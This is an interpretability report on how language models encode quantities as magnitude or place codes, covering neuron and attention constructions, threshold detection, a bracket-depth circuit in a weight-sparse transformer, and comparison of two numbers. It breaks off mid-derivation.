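# Magnitude codes and place codes: which computations each one makes easy

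## Two ways to represent a quantity, and what makes a computation cheap

Language models have to handle quantities such as years when continuing a sentence about a war, character counts when breaking lines in fixed-width text, and two numbers at once when adding. A model represents each quantity in its activations, the numbers that a neural network computes between its input and its output. Activations can represent a quantity in two basic ways. In a magnitude code, the quantity is a position along one direction, so the activations for later years lie further along it. In a place code, the quantity determines which of several features is active. A feature is a unit or direction that responds to something recognisable in the input, and each feature in a place code responds to a limited range of values, such as years around 1910 for one feature and years around 1920 for another. A plot of a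 feature's response against the quantity is its tuning curve. Tuning curves rise or fall steadily in a magnitude code and are bump-shaped in a place code.

The vocabulary comes from neuroscience. *Converting neural signals from place codes to rate codes* (Groh, 2001) describes a place code as an array of neurons, each of which responds best to a different value. The best-known example is the place cells of rodents, each of which fires only when the animal is at a particular spot. Motor commands use a rate code, in which the force of a muscle rises steadily with the total firing of its motor neurons. Artificial networks have no firing rate, so this report uses the term magnitude code instead of rate code.

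Researchers who study number in the brain have long suspected that the two formats suit different tasks. Chen and Verguts (2013), in *Spontaneous summation or numerosity-selective coding?*, summarise the view that responses that rise steadily with number suit judging which of two numbers is larger, while number-selective responses suit judging whether two numbers are the same. Whether something similar holds in a language model depends on what the parts of the model can compute easily.

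### The parts of a transformer

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, for each token position. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) treat the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Every layer takes its input from the stream by a linear projection and adds its output back in. One layer can therefore pass information to another many layers later, as long as nothing in between overwrites the directions they use.

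The simplest computation a later component can do on the stream is a linear readout. It multiplies each activation by a weight, sums the results and adds a constant, giving w·x + b, where x is the vector of activations. If the activations move along a straight line as the quantity grows, every linear readout changes in proportion to how far they move.

Bends come from neurons, which sit in the multilayer perceptron (MLP) block of each layer. The simplest neuron takes a linear readout and sets negative values to zero, computing ReLU(w·x + b), where ReLU(z) is the larger of z and 0. The block then adds a weighted sum of its neurons to the stream. Newer models such as Llama 3 replace the ReLU with a gated unit called SwiGLU, which multiplies two linear readouts together after bending one of them (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). Neuron counts for ReLU networks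 are exact and easy to check, but they apply only roughly to gated networks.

Attention moves information between positions. Each attention head computes a query vector from the position that is looking and a key vector from each position it could look at. The attention score is the product of the two, which comes to

score(i, j) = xᵢᵀ W xⱼ / √d,

where W is the head's QK matrix and d is the number of dimensions in its queries and keys. For any one query, the score is a linear readout of the other position's vector, with weights that the query supplies. A softmax then turns scores into attention weights: it exponentiates each score and divides by the total, so that the weights are positive and sum to one. Only differences between scores matter. A lead of 1 gives a position 2.7 times the weight of its rival, and a lead of 5 gives it 148 times. Since the weights have to sum to one, a head with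 nothing useful to find still has to put its attention somewhere, and models commonly use an attention sink for this, a position or learned constant that absorbs attention when nothing else scores higher.

A transformer also rescales the vector before each block. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual form, layer normalisation, as a projection onto a sphere of fixed radius followed by learned adjustments. This matters for quantities because downstream components receive the vector's direction but lose most of the information in its length.

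### Four codes for the numbers 0 to 9

Let n be the quantity.

A magnitude code sets x(n) = g(n)·u, where u is a fixed direction and g always increases or always decreases with n. The simplest choice is g(n) = n, but g can also be a logarithm. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) fitted linear regressions to activations of Mistral-7B, a small open model, to recover the logarithm of a number. On synthetic prompts, R² was above 0.998 for both decimal and scientific notation. On numbers from real research papers, it was 0.51.

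In a place code, each unit has a preferred value c, and its activation for a quantity n is T(n − c), where T is a bump that peaks at zero. In the sharpest version, the one-hot code, T is 1 at zero and 0 at every other integer, so exactly one unit is active.

In a thermometer code, each unit has a cutoff k and is 1 when the quantity n is at least k and 0 otherwise. As n grows, more units switch on and those already on stay on, like mercury rising past the marks on a tube.

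A periodic code with period P represents n as the point (cos 2πn/P, sin 2πn/P) on a circle. Values one period apart map to the same point.

| n | Magnitude | One-hot place (units 0–9) | Thermometer (units 1–9) | Periodic, P = 10 | Angle for P = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1000000000 | 000000000 | (1.00, 0.00) | 0° |
| 1 | 1 | 0100000000 | 100000000 | (0.81, 0.59) | 72° |
| 2 | 2 | 0010000000 | 110000000 | (0.31, 0.95) | 144° |
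| 3 | 3 | 0001000000 | 111000000 | (−0.31, 0.95) | 216° |
| 4 | 4 | 0000100000 | 111100000 | (−0.81, 0.59) | 288° |
| 5 | 5 | 0000010000 | 111110000 | (−1.00, 0.00) | 0° |
| 6 | 6 | 0000001000 | 111111000 | (−0.81, −0.59) | 72° |
| 7 | 7 | 0000000100 | 111111100 | (−0.31, −0.95) | 144° |
| 8 | 8 | 0000000010 | 111111110 | (0.31, −0.95) | 216° |
| 9 | 9 | 0000000001 | 111111111 | (0.81, −0.59) | 288° |

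The circle of period 10 gives each of the ten digits its own point, but it puts 10 at the same point as 0. The circle of period 5 puts 3 and 8 at the same point. Periodic codes also occur in practice. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) cites earlier work in which different families of language models converged on similar sinusoidal representations of numbers.

### Converting one code into another

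Write p₀ to p₉ for the units of the one-hot code. A linear readout that weights each unit by its own value gives the magnitude:

0·p₀ + 1·p₁ + … + 9·p₉ = n.

Unit k of the thermometer code is the cumulative sum pₖ + pₖ₊₁ + … + p₉, which is 1 exactly when the active unit is k or higher. Weights of cos(2πc/P) and sin(2πc/P) on unit c give a circle of period P, for any P. In general, for any function f, smooth or not, the readout that gives unit c the weight f(c) returns f(n).

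The thermometer code is just as flexible, because taking differences between adjacent units undoes the cumulative sum. If we fix t₀ at 1 and t₁₀ at 0, the difference t_c − t_(c+1) is 1 when n = c and 0 otherwise. The sum of the nine units, t₁ to t₉, is n.

Circles work too if there are enough of them. The ten digits need ten coordinates: a constant, two for each of the circles with periods 10, 5, 10/3 and 5/2, and one alternating unit that is +1 on even digits and −1 on odd ones. The constant and waves of these periods, aligned to peak at c, add up there and cancel at the other nine digits. Something like this may happen in brains. Grid cells fire at regularly spaced locations, and *Sparseness yields place cells from grid cells* models how a linear combination of them produces place cells when it is optimised to keep each output silent most of the time.

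Going from a single magnitude direction to a place code is a different matter. Linear readouts of n have the form an + b, and none of those is 1 at n = 4 and 0 at the nine other digits. It takes neurons. Three are enough for one value c:

ReLU(n − c + 1) − 2 ReLU(n − c) + ReLU(n − c − 1).

At integers below c, all three terms are zero. At n = c the first term is 1 and the others are 0. At any integer m steps above c the sum is (m + 1) − 2m + (m − 1) = 0. Between the integers the function is a triangle with its tip at c. Numerical analysts call this triangle a hat function, and the finite element method uses weighted sums of hats to represent any function made of straight pieces. He, Li and colleagues (2018), in *ReLU Deep Neural Networks and Linear Finite Elements*, give the general version of the formula for points with any spacing. The weights in the formula are the reciprocals of the spacing,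 so a code whose values are close together needs large weights to separate them.

The difference ReLU(n − k + 1) − ReLU(n − k) produces the step of a thermometer unit, since it is 0 for integers n below k and 1 from k upwards.

Neighbouring hats share neurons, so the full conversion takes fewer than three neurons per value. *Finite Element Representation Network (FERN) for Operator Learning* (2025) writes any piecewise-linear function of one number with one ReLU for each change of slope. On the digits 0 to 9, the slope can change only at 1, 2, …, 8. The constant and n itself need no extra neurons, because n is already in the residual stream. Eight neurons therefore yield all ten place units, and with them every function of the digit. A single function may need far fewer, such as one neuron for one kink or two for a step, but odd versus even needs all eight because the slope flips at every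 digit from 1 to 8. The network also doesn't have to put the place code back into the residual stream, because the neurons' output weights can combine the kinks directly into the one function that a later layer uses.

Monkeys may have the same arrangement. In *Monotonic Coding of Numerosity in Macaque Lateral Intraparietal Area*, Roitman, Brannon and Platt (2007) recorded neurons with graded responses to the number of items in view, from 2 to 32. They suggested that these neurons might provide input to others that respond to specific numbers, such as 4.

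A full place code permits every linear readout, and a magnitude code permits every function given enough neurons. The two codes therefore differ in how easy they make a computation, not in whether they make it possible.

### The costs

The table compares the two codes on five resource requirements for N values, 0 to N − 1, with a step of δ between neighbours in the magnitude code.

| Cost | Magnitude | One-hot place | Thermometer | One circle of period N |
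|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions | 1 | N | N − 1 | 2 |
| Activation norm at value n | nδ | 1 | √n | 1 |
| Distance between neighbours (resistance to noise) | δ | √2 | 1 | 2 sin(π/N) |
| Neurons that make every function of n readable | N − 2 | 0 | 0 | N − 3 |
| Different values a learner must see to fix a linear readout | 2 | N | N | 3 |

Dimensions are scarce because every layer shares the same stream. Elhage and colleagues compare them to bandwidth. They note that the stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones, while a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons. Halfway through a 50-layer model, by their count, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by a hundred to one. A one-hot code for 150 character counts would use 150 of those dimensions to represent one quantity.

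The neuron row follows from counting. A linear readout combines the constant, the independent directions in which the code varies, and the outputs of any neurons the network adds. To produce every function of N values, it needs at least N of these in total, so a code that varies in D directions needs N − 1 − D added neurons. The one-hot code needs none because it varies in N − 1 directions (its activations always sum to one, which removes a direction).

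A magnitude code has trouble with the activation norm, which is the length of the vector. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, a study of how a language model counts characters, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) note that placing 150 positions along a straight line either gives the last position an enormous norm or packs the positions too closely to tell apart. Normalisation makes this worse. Suppose the rest of the stream has length 50, at right angles to the magnitude direction, and each count adds 1 along that direction. After rescaling to unit length, going from 0 to 1 changes the coordinate by 0.02, but going from 149 to 150 changes it by only about 0.0006, roughly thirty times less. Putting zero in the middle of the range halves the largest norm but doesn't solve the problem.

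Noise is variation in activations that is unrelated to n, and its effect depends on its size relative to the gaps between values. Which code handles noise better depends on whether the task is to tell values apart or to recover n itself. Suppose the ten digits are encoded as vectors with norm at most 1, and every dimension has independent noise of the same size σ. Neighbouring digits are then 0.22 apart in a magnitude code centred on 4.5, while any two digits are 1.41 apart in a one-hot place code, so the place code is better for telling 6 from 7. But a linear readout that recovers n has an error of 4.5σ from the magnitude code and about 9σ from the one-hot code, because the second readout combines noise from ten units.

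Margins calculated by assuming equal noise everywhere are a first approximation. *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise* (2026) measured the variability of number representations in three language models and found that it falls as numbers get larger, three to five times more steeply along the main magnitude axis than in other dimensions. The variability also correlated with how common a number is in text (rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.85).

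The codes also differ in how much training data they need. When a network learns a linear readout by gradient descent, each example changes a weight in proportion to the activity of its input unit. In a one-hot code for years, the weight on the 1937 unit changes only when the training text contains 1937, and the weight for a year that never appears keeps its initial value. In a magnitude code, all years share one weight, so examples of any two years are enough to determine a straight-line rule for all of them. In a thermometer code, a single example at n changes the weights of all units with cutoffs up to n, but determining every weight still takes examples at N different values. With broad bumps, an example at one value also changes the weights of units that prefer nearby values. This sharing helps when nearby values call for similar outputs and hurts when they don't, as when telling odd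 numbers from even ones.

### Bent lines and smooth place codes

Real networks seldom use the pure forms, and two of the mixed forms are easy to misread.

Even if every unit's activity rises steadily with n, the population's activity need not follow a straight line. In a thermometer code, no unit's activity falls as n grows, but each step from n to n + 1 switches on a new unit and is therefore at a right angle to all earlier steps. The distance from 0 to 9 is √9 = 3, whereas it would be 9 along a straight line with steps of the same length. The path is straight only if the units' tuning curves are vertically stretched, shifted or flipped copies of a single curve. This is true of the model neurons of Chen and Verguts: half follow 9.01 log n + 40.2 and the other half follow −5.34 log n + 54.6, so apart from noise the whole population moves along one direction as log n grows. The path bends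 if the units have different cutoffs or if some level off early. A regression can still recover n from a bent path (the sum of the thermometer units is n), so a successful linear probe does not identify the code.

Labeling single units does not settle the shape either. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, extracted features from Google's Gemma-2 models and called a feature selective if its peak exceeds three times its mean, and monotonic if its tuning curve almost never reverses direction. For the nesting depth of brackets, 15 of the top 20 features in one layer of the smaller model were selective and 4 were monotonic. The categories can overlap. If the mean weights the ten digits equally, the thermometer units with cutoffs 7, 8 and 9 pass both tests. Search methods can also hide one kind of unit. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation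 Real?* (2026) audited 17 language models and found rising units mixed with bell-shaped ones. Ranking neurons by their linear correlation with the number returned only the rising ones, because a bump in the middle of the range has little linear correlation with the number.

The other mixed form is a place code in too few dimensions. Suppose the ten digits sit in a ring, with 9 next to 0 to avoid special cases at the ends, and each digit's vector has cosine similarity 1/2 with each neighbour's and 0 with the rest. Now keep only the five dimensions that preserve most of the similarity. Because every digit has the same relation to its neighbours, the best dimensions are waves around the ring: a constant, a circle of period 10 and a circle of period 5. Each of these changes slowly from one digit to the next, so the ten points fall along a smooth curve. The path that activations trace as a quantity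 increases is the number curve, which most papers call the feature manifold. A place code squeezed in this way is also a periodic code that keeps only the long periods.

After squeezing, the cosine similarity between two digits in the ten-digit example is 1, 0.70, 0.12, −0.15, −0.01 and 0.12 at distances 0 to 5. It falls below zero and comes back up, where the original was flat. Gurnee and colleagues call this ringing. They produced it by squeezing 150 such vectors into five dimensions, and they found a similar pattern in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, where six dimensions hold 95% of the variation among the model's average activations for 150 character counts. They consider a rippled curve like this a good compromise between using N dimensions and using one.

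The smoothness depends on the overlap. In a strict one-hot code, 3 and 4 are no more alike than 3 and 9, so no five dimensions preserve the code better than any others, and compressing it at random scatters the points. A smooth curve in a plot also doesn't prove that a model uses the positions between the points, because researchers usually average the activations for each value and draw the curve through the averages. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) tested whether the apparent ring of weekdays in language models has meaningful positions between the days, and the evidence favoured seven separate states.

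## Detecting that a quantity has passed a fixed threshold

The simplest test on a quantity is whether it has reached a fixed value t. A model writing Python needs this test when it finishes a list of numbers, because the next token should be "]" if one bracket is open and "]]" if two are open.

### One cutoff

With a magnitude code, a single neuron can compute the ramp ReLU(n − t), which is 0 for every n up to t and grows by 1 with each step after that. The ramp is useful when a later component needs the amount by which n exceeds t, but it is a poor yes-or-no signal because it is twenty times larger at t + 20 than at t + 1. Adding a second neuron cancels the growth and produces the step of a thermometer unit, ReLU(n − t + 1) − ReLU(n − t).

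When the cutoff decides between two next tokens, the network doesn't need either neuron, because the final softmax provides the nonlinearity. Suppose the logit of "]]" (its score before the softmax) exceeds that of "]" by a(n − t + ½). If all other tokens have negligible probability, the probability of "]]" is 1/(1 + e^(−a(n − t + ½))). With a = 9.2, that is 1% at n = t − 1 and 99% at n = t.

In a one-hot place code for the values 0 to N − 1, the sum p_t + … + p_(N−1) is 0 when the value is below t and 1 otherwise. Computing it takes no extra neurons, but it takes N − t weights, all of which must be correct. A thermometer code already has a unit for each threshold, so it needs only one weight.

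Gaps in the training data cause different errors in the two codes. If t = 5 and the training examples never include 7, the weight on unit 7 stays untrained, so a place-code readout can be right at 6 and 8 but wrong at 7. A magnitude-code readout that is right at 6 and 8 is also right at 7, but the location of its cutoff depends on the examples nearest to it. If the only examples are 2 and 8, every cutoff between them fits the data.

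Broad tuning curves make the step at the threshold more gradual in a place code. Suppose each unit responds with 1 at its own value, 0.5 at the two neighbouring values and 0 elsewhere. Half the sum of the units from t upwards is then 0 at t − 2, 0.25 at t − 1, 0.75 at t and 1 at t + 1. It is still below 0.5 for every integer below t and above 0.5 for every integer from t upwards.

### A narrow band

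The advantage reverses when testing whether n lies in a narrow band. To detect n = c, a place code needs one weight on one unit, while a magnitude code needs the three-neuron hat function. Detecting a flat band several integers wide with a magnitude code takes four neurons, two for each edge.

| Output | Magnitude | One-hot place | Thermometer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if n ≥ t, otherwise 0 | 2 neurons | N − t weights | 1 weight |
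| 1 if n = c, otherwise 0 | 3 neurons | 1 weight | 2 weights |
| 1 if a ≤ n ≤ b (b > a), otherwise 0 | 4 neurons | b − a + 1 weights | 2 weights |

These counts apply to clean outputs of 0 and 1 away from the ends of the range. If only the sign of the output matters, two neurons are enough: w − ReLU(n − c) − ReLU(c − n) equals w − |n − c|, which is positive only when n is within a distance w of c. If the readout can also use n directly, one neuron is enough, because w + (n − c) − 2 ReLU(n − c) is the same function.

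Competition between output tokens can also pick out single values. If the token for k closing brackets has the logit kn − k²/2, which is linear in n, then the token with k = n always has the highest logit, because kn − k²/2 equals n²/2 − (n − k)²/2. Its lead is small, though. At n = 4, the logits for three and four brackets are 7.5 and 8, so a network that works this way raises the logits of wrong answers along with that of the right one.

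### Noise and compressed scales

In a magnitude code, noise causes errors mostly at values next to the cutoff. For example, if the digits 0 to 9 are scaled to run from −1 to 1, with t = 5 and noise of standard deviation 0.1, the readout misclassifies 4 and 5 about 13% of the time, 3 and 6 about 0.04% of the time, and digits further out almost never. In a one-hot place code with the same noise in every unit, the best readout weights the units for 5 to 9 by +1 and the units for 0 to 4 by −1, and it misclassifies every digit about 0.08% of the time. The place code is therefore much more accurate for 4 and 5 and slightly less accurate for the other eight digits.

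On a logarithmic scale, the error rate also depends on where the cutoff is. The gap between t − 1 and t is log(t/(t − 1)), or roughly 1/t. With noise of 0.1 on that scale and the cutoff halfway between the two values, the error rate at t is 7.5% for t = 4 and 45% for t = 40. In the second case, every value from 36 to 43 has an error rate above 16%. A constant offset, such as leakage from an unrelated feature, multiplies the cutoff by a constant factor. An offset of 0.1 moves a cutoff of 3.5 to about 3.8, which changes no integer's classification. The same offset moves a cutoff of 39.5 to 43.7, so the readout wrongly classifies 40 to 43 as below the threshold. These error rates assume equal noise at all values. *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise* found that variability in three language models falls as numbers grow, so the actual error rates at large cutoffs may be lower.

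Counting with attention also compresses the scale. *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm* (Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) analyses a single head that counts spaces from a boundary token at the end of the text. On inputs that contain only spaces, the head's output lies at position n/(n + γ) on a line segment, where n is the number of spaces and γ is the attention weight on the boundary token relative to one space. The steps therefore shrink as n grows. To recover every count up to L after rounding, the construction needs γ of order L². This keeps all the counts near the start of the segment, so the readout has to magnify the result by a factor of the same order. An MLP can invert the softmax average instead, but the construction in *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (2024) needs an MLP whose width grows in proportion to the context length.

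Detecting a single threshold requires far less magnification than recovering the full count. The gap between the values for t − 1 and t is γ/((t + γ)(t − 1 + γ)), which is largest, at roughly 1/(4t), when γ is about t. A head tuned to t = 20 therefore needs a magnification of about 80, regardless of text length, provided the head attends only to spaces and the boundary token.

Large models also show compression, though perhaps for a different reason. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) fitted linear readouts of a running count in six open-weight models and extended them to counts beyond each model's reliable range. At the earliest layer tested, the readout kept rising, at 0.3 to 0.5 times its earlier slope in five models and 0.06 times in the sixth. At the last layer, it fell as the true count rose, so a threshold detector placed there could switch off again at higher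 counts.

### Softmax against a sink

An attention head can apply a cutoff with no MLP neurons at all. Suppose the query grows with n, so that each of M positions gets a score of an, and an attention sink has a constant score b. The share of attention that does not go to the sink is

M e^(an) / (M e^(an) + e^b) = 1/(1 + e^(−(an + log M − b))).

This is the same S-shaped curve as in the two-token case. The head is half on at n = (b − log M)/a, and it goes from 1% to 99% between neighbouring integers if a = 9.2. Adding positions lowers the cutoff, but at that slope doubling M lowers it by only 0.08.

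For the head to output almost nothing below the cutoff, the sink's own contribution must also be close to zero. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) makes this point about gating in general: a high sink score moves attention away from other tokens, but the sink's value must also be close to zero for the head to perform no operation.

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) studies a task in which a model must output the average of the earlier tokens at a trigger token and zero everywhere else. It proves that a single softmax layer with vanishing error must put nearly all its attention on the first token, which acts as a sink, at every non-trigger position. Attention that replaces the softmax with a ReLU can solve the task without a sink, because its weights don't have to sum to one. The real heads cited in the paper, such as one in Gemma 7B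 that switches on at apostrophes, respond to a category of input. Detecting that a quantity has passed a threshold needs the same switch, but with a query that varies with the quantity.

### The bracket circuit in a weight-sparse transformer

Researchers at OpenAI found a graded switch of this kind. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections and a person can trace them. One of their test tasks is the choice between "]" and "]]" at the end of a flat or nested list. The circuit works in three steps:

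1. The embedding of the token "[" writes to three channels of the residual stream, which serve as bracket detectors.
2. A head in layer 2 sums the detectors into one value channel. Its query is close to zero and its keys are constant, so it attends equally to all positions and averages the detector over the context. It writes the average to a single residual channel, number 1249, whose size represents the list depth.
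3. A head in layer 4 uses that channel as its query. In a flat list the score is far below the attention sink, and the head stays off. In a nested list the score is far above the sink, and the head writes to another channel that raises the probability of "]]".

The sink is a learned constant in the softmax denominator, so it has no value vector. This circuit uses a magnitude code for depth, but its range is very short. Gao and colleagues observe that the depth node takes three distinct values, one each for outside a list, inside a single list and inside a doubly nested list.

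They count 7 nodes and 4 edges in the circuit. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel, and an edge is one nonzero weight. Another 283 edges connect the circuit's six channels to the rest of the network. The simplified description omits these edges, along with 11 attention channels and 48 MLP neurons that have another 1,217 edges.

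To find their circuits, Gao and colleagues froze as many nodes as possible at their average activation over the training data while keeping the task loss at 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% on the correct token. When they instead deleted only the circuits' nodes, performance on the tasks fell sharply. They tested their descriptions of individual nodes by activation patching.

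They then simplified the bracket circuit by hand in two ways. Layer 3 also writes to the depth channel, in a pattern that closely follows layer 2, so they removed layer 3's contribution and scaled up layer 2's. To justify this, they tested replacing layer 3's contribution with a linear function of layer 2's. This raised the loss on general code by 0.0007 nats per token, compared with 0.004 when they set layer 3's contribution to zero. They removed a final MLP in a similar way. They say they are "reasonably confident" in their account of the circuit, which is less confidence than they express in their account of a simpler circuit for closing quotation marks.

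### Why long lists fool the model

The circuit should fail in two ways. First, it cannot detect whether a bracket belongs to the current list, so an unmatched "[" earlier in the context should count towards the depth. Gao and colleagues put one in a code comment, and the model closed a flat list with "]]". Second, the circuit uses averaging, and each extra list element adds tokens without adding to the depth. The depth signal therefore shrinks as the list grows, and a long nested list should look flat. The full, unpruned model did answer "]" on long nested lists.

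The plots in the first edition of *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* cover lists of up to about 70 elements. Over that range, the depth channel falls from roughly 0.275 to 0.1, and the probability of the correct answer falls from roughly 0.8 to 0.2.

Such a circuit works only over a narrow range of context lengths. With k open brackets among N tokens, the average is k/N. A fixed cutoff θ separates k = 1 from k = 2 only if 1/N < θ ≤ 2/N, so the longest context the circuit can handle is twice the shortest. With θ = 1/40, it wrongly predicts "]]" for a flat list in a context of 30 tokens and "]" for a nested list in a context of 100 tokens.

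A sink in the averaging head widens the range of context lengths that one cutoff can serve. If the sink has the weight of γ tokens, the average becomes k/(N + γ), and N + γ has to stay within a factor of two. With γ = 100, the range runs from 5 tokens to just under 110. A pure average over the list alone would shrink sevenfold between 10 and 70 elements, but the channel in the real model shrinks less than threefold over the whole plot, so earlier code or the head's sink probably adds to the denominator.

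A transformer could easily avoid the failure. A head that attends only to "[" tokens and a sink produces k/(k + γ), which doesn't depend on the number of elements. Alternatively, the averaging head could carry a second channel that marks the first token of the context. This channel averages to 1/N, and the linear readout k/N − 1.5/N is positive for two brackets and negative for one at every length. The difference still shrinks as N grows, but layer normalisation can scale it back up. Shaffy and colleagues cite a construction by Chiang and Cholak (2022) that decides whether a string has an odd number of 1s and uses normalisation in the same way to keep its output confident on long inputs.

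### What the sparse circuit says about ordinary models

Gao and colleagues report that the long-list attack also works on dense models (ordinary models, with most weights nonzero) of similar capability, but they give no figures. This is good evidence that dense models also dilute the depth signal, but weaker evidence that they contain the same circuit, because any uniform average would dilute the signal. *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2022) traced a transformer's failure on long sequences to attention that returns frequencies instead of counts. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) proves that, without positional encodings or causal masking, attention gives "10" and "1100" the same representation because their proportions are equal.

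Sparse training may also favour a magnitude code, because it limits the number of nonzero weights. Detecting a threshold takes N − t nonzero weights with a place code but can take only one with a magnitude code. The saving is small when there are only three depths to represent, so it is a reason for caution but doesn't fully explain the circuit. The bias could be large for quantities with a hundred values.

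The pruning method also has problems. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a replication on other tasks, trained new sparse models and pruned them for a nonsense task, which was to follow a male name with "is" and a female name with "when". About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for the sensible version with pronouns. Some nodes also changed their role after pruning. The replication set removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to averages, and it did not examine the bracket circuit. There is better evidence for that circuit than its pruning score, because it predicted the two attacks that succeeded on the full model, and a subset of nodes that was merely convenient would have been unlikely to do so.

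Dense models seem to handle the task less cleanly. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) tested seven of them, from 124 million to 7 billion parameters, on code that needed one to four closing parentheses. All were perfect with one or two, but the GPT-2 models scored 0% with four. In CodeLlama-7b, 852 neurons favoured the correct token at least 70% of the time at one depth, 6 at two depths, and none at three or four. A neuron that always favours ")" is right whenever one parenthesis is due, so this count is not evidence for 852 place units. One attention head was correct nearly 100% of the time at all four depths, but the model averaged 96% because other components interfered with that head's signal.

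One CodeLlama neuron behaves much as a magnitude readout would. Its average activation is −1.04 when one closing parenthesis is due and 1.29 when four are due. Negative activation promotes ")", while positive activation promotes both ")))" and "))))". Rai and colleagues find that components throughout the models promote the correct token most but also promote wrong ones, which they call noisy promotion. The linear logits described earlier have the same property. But a place code with imprecise output weights could also produce it, and Bassi and Tomar's features for bracket depth in Gemma-2 were mostly selective, so it is still unclear which code dense models use for depth.

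### Other circuits that accumulate a signal

Few other circuits from 2025 and 2026 test a quantity against a fixed cutoff. The most similar ones use a cutoff that varies. For example, in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) found three heads in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct whose combined output grows as a text approaches a target length that comes from the prompt.

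A better candidate comes from experiments in which researchers add a vector for a concept such as bread to a model's activations and ask the model whether it detects the concept. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces the model's answer to late features that act as gates and produce "No" by default. Many earlier features, which the paper calls evidence carriers, respond to the added vector and suppress the gates. When the researchers removed the carriers, gate activity rose. If the carriers' contributions add up along the direction that a gate reads, their total is a magnitude code for evidence, and the gate works like ReLU(b − total), which reaches zero once the total reaches b. The removals show that carriers suppress the gates, but a fixed threshold would also require the answer to change at about the same total whichever carriers supply it.

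## Comparing two numbers held in the same context

To decide whether 61 is larger than 47, a network has to run a threshold test whose threshold is itself part of the input. The two numbers sit at different token positions in the prompt, so an attention head first has to copy one of them to the position of the other. The head adds its output to the residual stream, which then holds the sum x(a) + y(b), where a and b are the two numbers and x and y are the codes that represent them. Any linear readout of this sum has the form

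F(a) + G(b),

where F(a) is w·x(a) and G(b) is w·y(b) plus the readout's constant. Neither term depends on both numbers at once, and this limits what the readout can decide when a threshold at zero follows it.

### Larger or smaller

Suppose that F(a) + G(b) is positive exactly when a is larger than b. Then F(4) + G(3) is positive, because 4 is larger than 3, while F(3) + G(3) is not, because 3 isn't larger than itself. The two sums share the term G(3), so F(4) must be larger than F(3). The same argument works for any two values p > q:

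F(p) + G(q) > 0 ≥ F(q) + G(q), so F(p) > F(q).

F must therefore increase strictly with a. By the same reasoning, G must decrease strictly with b, since F(4) + G(3) > 0 ≥ F(4) + G(4).

This holds for every code. With a magnitude code, F(a) = a and G(b) = −b − ½ work. With a one-hot place code, the readout has to give the units increasing weights, such as 0, 1, …, 9, and these weights turn the place code into a magnitude. A single circle works only for part of its length, because every linear readout of a circle is a wave, and a wave rises for only half a period. Comparing the digits 0 to 9 therefore requires a period of at least 18.

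Any network that compares numbers with one linear readout must have a direction along which activations rise with the number, so finding such a direction is weak evidence about how the network stores numbers.

The two projections also have to line up closely. With H(b) defined as −G(b), the answers are correct only if F(b) ≤ H(b) < F(b + 1) at every b, so the values of F and H have to alternate throughout the range. On a logarithmic scale, the step from 98 to 99 is 0.010, or 0.4% of the distance from 10 to 99. If the two projections are misaligned there by 1% of the range, the readout gives wrong answers for numbers one or two apart.

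The requirement is looser if a and b always differ. The proof then needs a third value between p and q, so F has to rise only between values at least two apart. If a and b always differ by at least 10, F has to rise only between values at least 20 apart.

Gradient descent can find these increasing weights without training on every pair. Cheng and Lippl (2026), in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, represent each item in an ordered list by its own orthogonal vector, which is a place code. They train models on neighbouring pairs only and test them on distant pairs. A purely additive model learns a rank for each item and computes the difference between the two ranks, so it gets untrained pairs right. But it cannot store an exception. If the sixth item beats the fourth in the training data, contrary to the order, the model gives the fourth, fifth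 and sixth items the same rank. At the other extreme, a model with one unit for each pair works as a lookup table, which can store any exception but has no answer for untrained pairs. A ReLU network with one hidden layer of random weights scores about 0.15 on the paper's scale from purely additive (0) to purely pairwise (1).

Regularisation can also put the stored items on a line. Singh (2026), in *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, fixes a readout direction and requires a margin γ between neighbouring items. The embeddings with the smallest total squared length then lie exactly along the readout direction, evenly spaced around zero, because any component off that line adds length without helping the comparison. With γ = 1, four items sit at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5.

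Singh also trained a one-layer transformer on comparisons between neighbouring items in a ranked set of 15. At its best checkpoint, the first principal component of the embeddings (the direction in which they vary most) had a correlation of 0.96 with the items' ranks, and the model was more confident about pairs that were further apart. The order degraded with further training, and no intervention tested whether the model used it. The items at the two ends were also further out than they would be if the spacing were equal.

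A logistic loss explains these stretched ends better than Singh's account, which attributes them to each end item having only one neighbour. The constraints in the proof also have that property, but they give even spacing. At the optimum of the logistic loss, the push to widen a gap balances the pull of the length penalty on all items above the gap. That pull is strongest for the middle gap (in the four-item example, the positions above the three gaps sum to 1.5, 2 and 1.5), so the middle gap is narrowest.

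### Equal or unequal

Now suppose that F(a) + G(b) is positive exactly when a equals b. For the values 3 and 4, this means

- F(3) + G(3) > 0
- F(4) + G(4) > 0
- F(3) + G(4) ≤ 0
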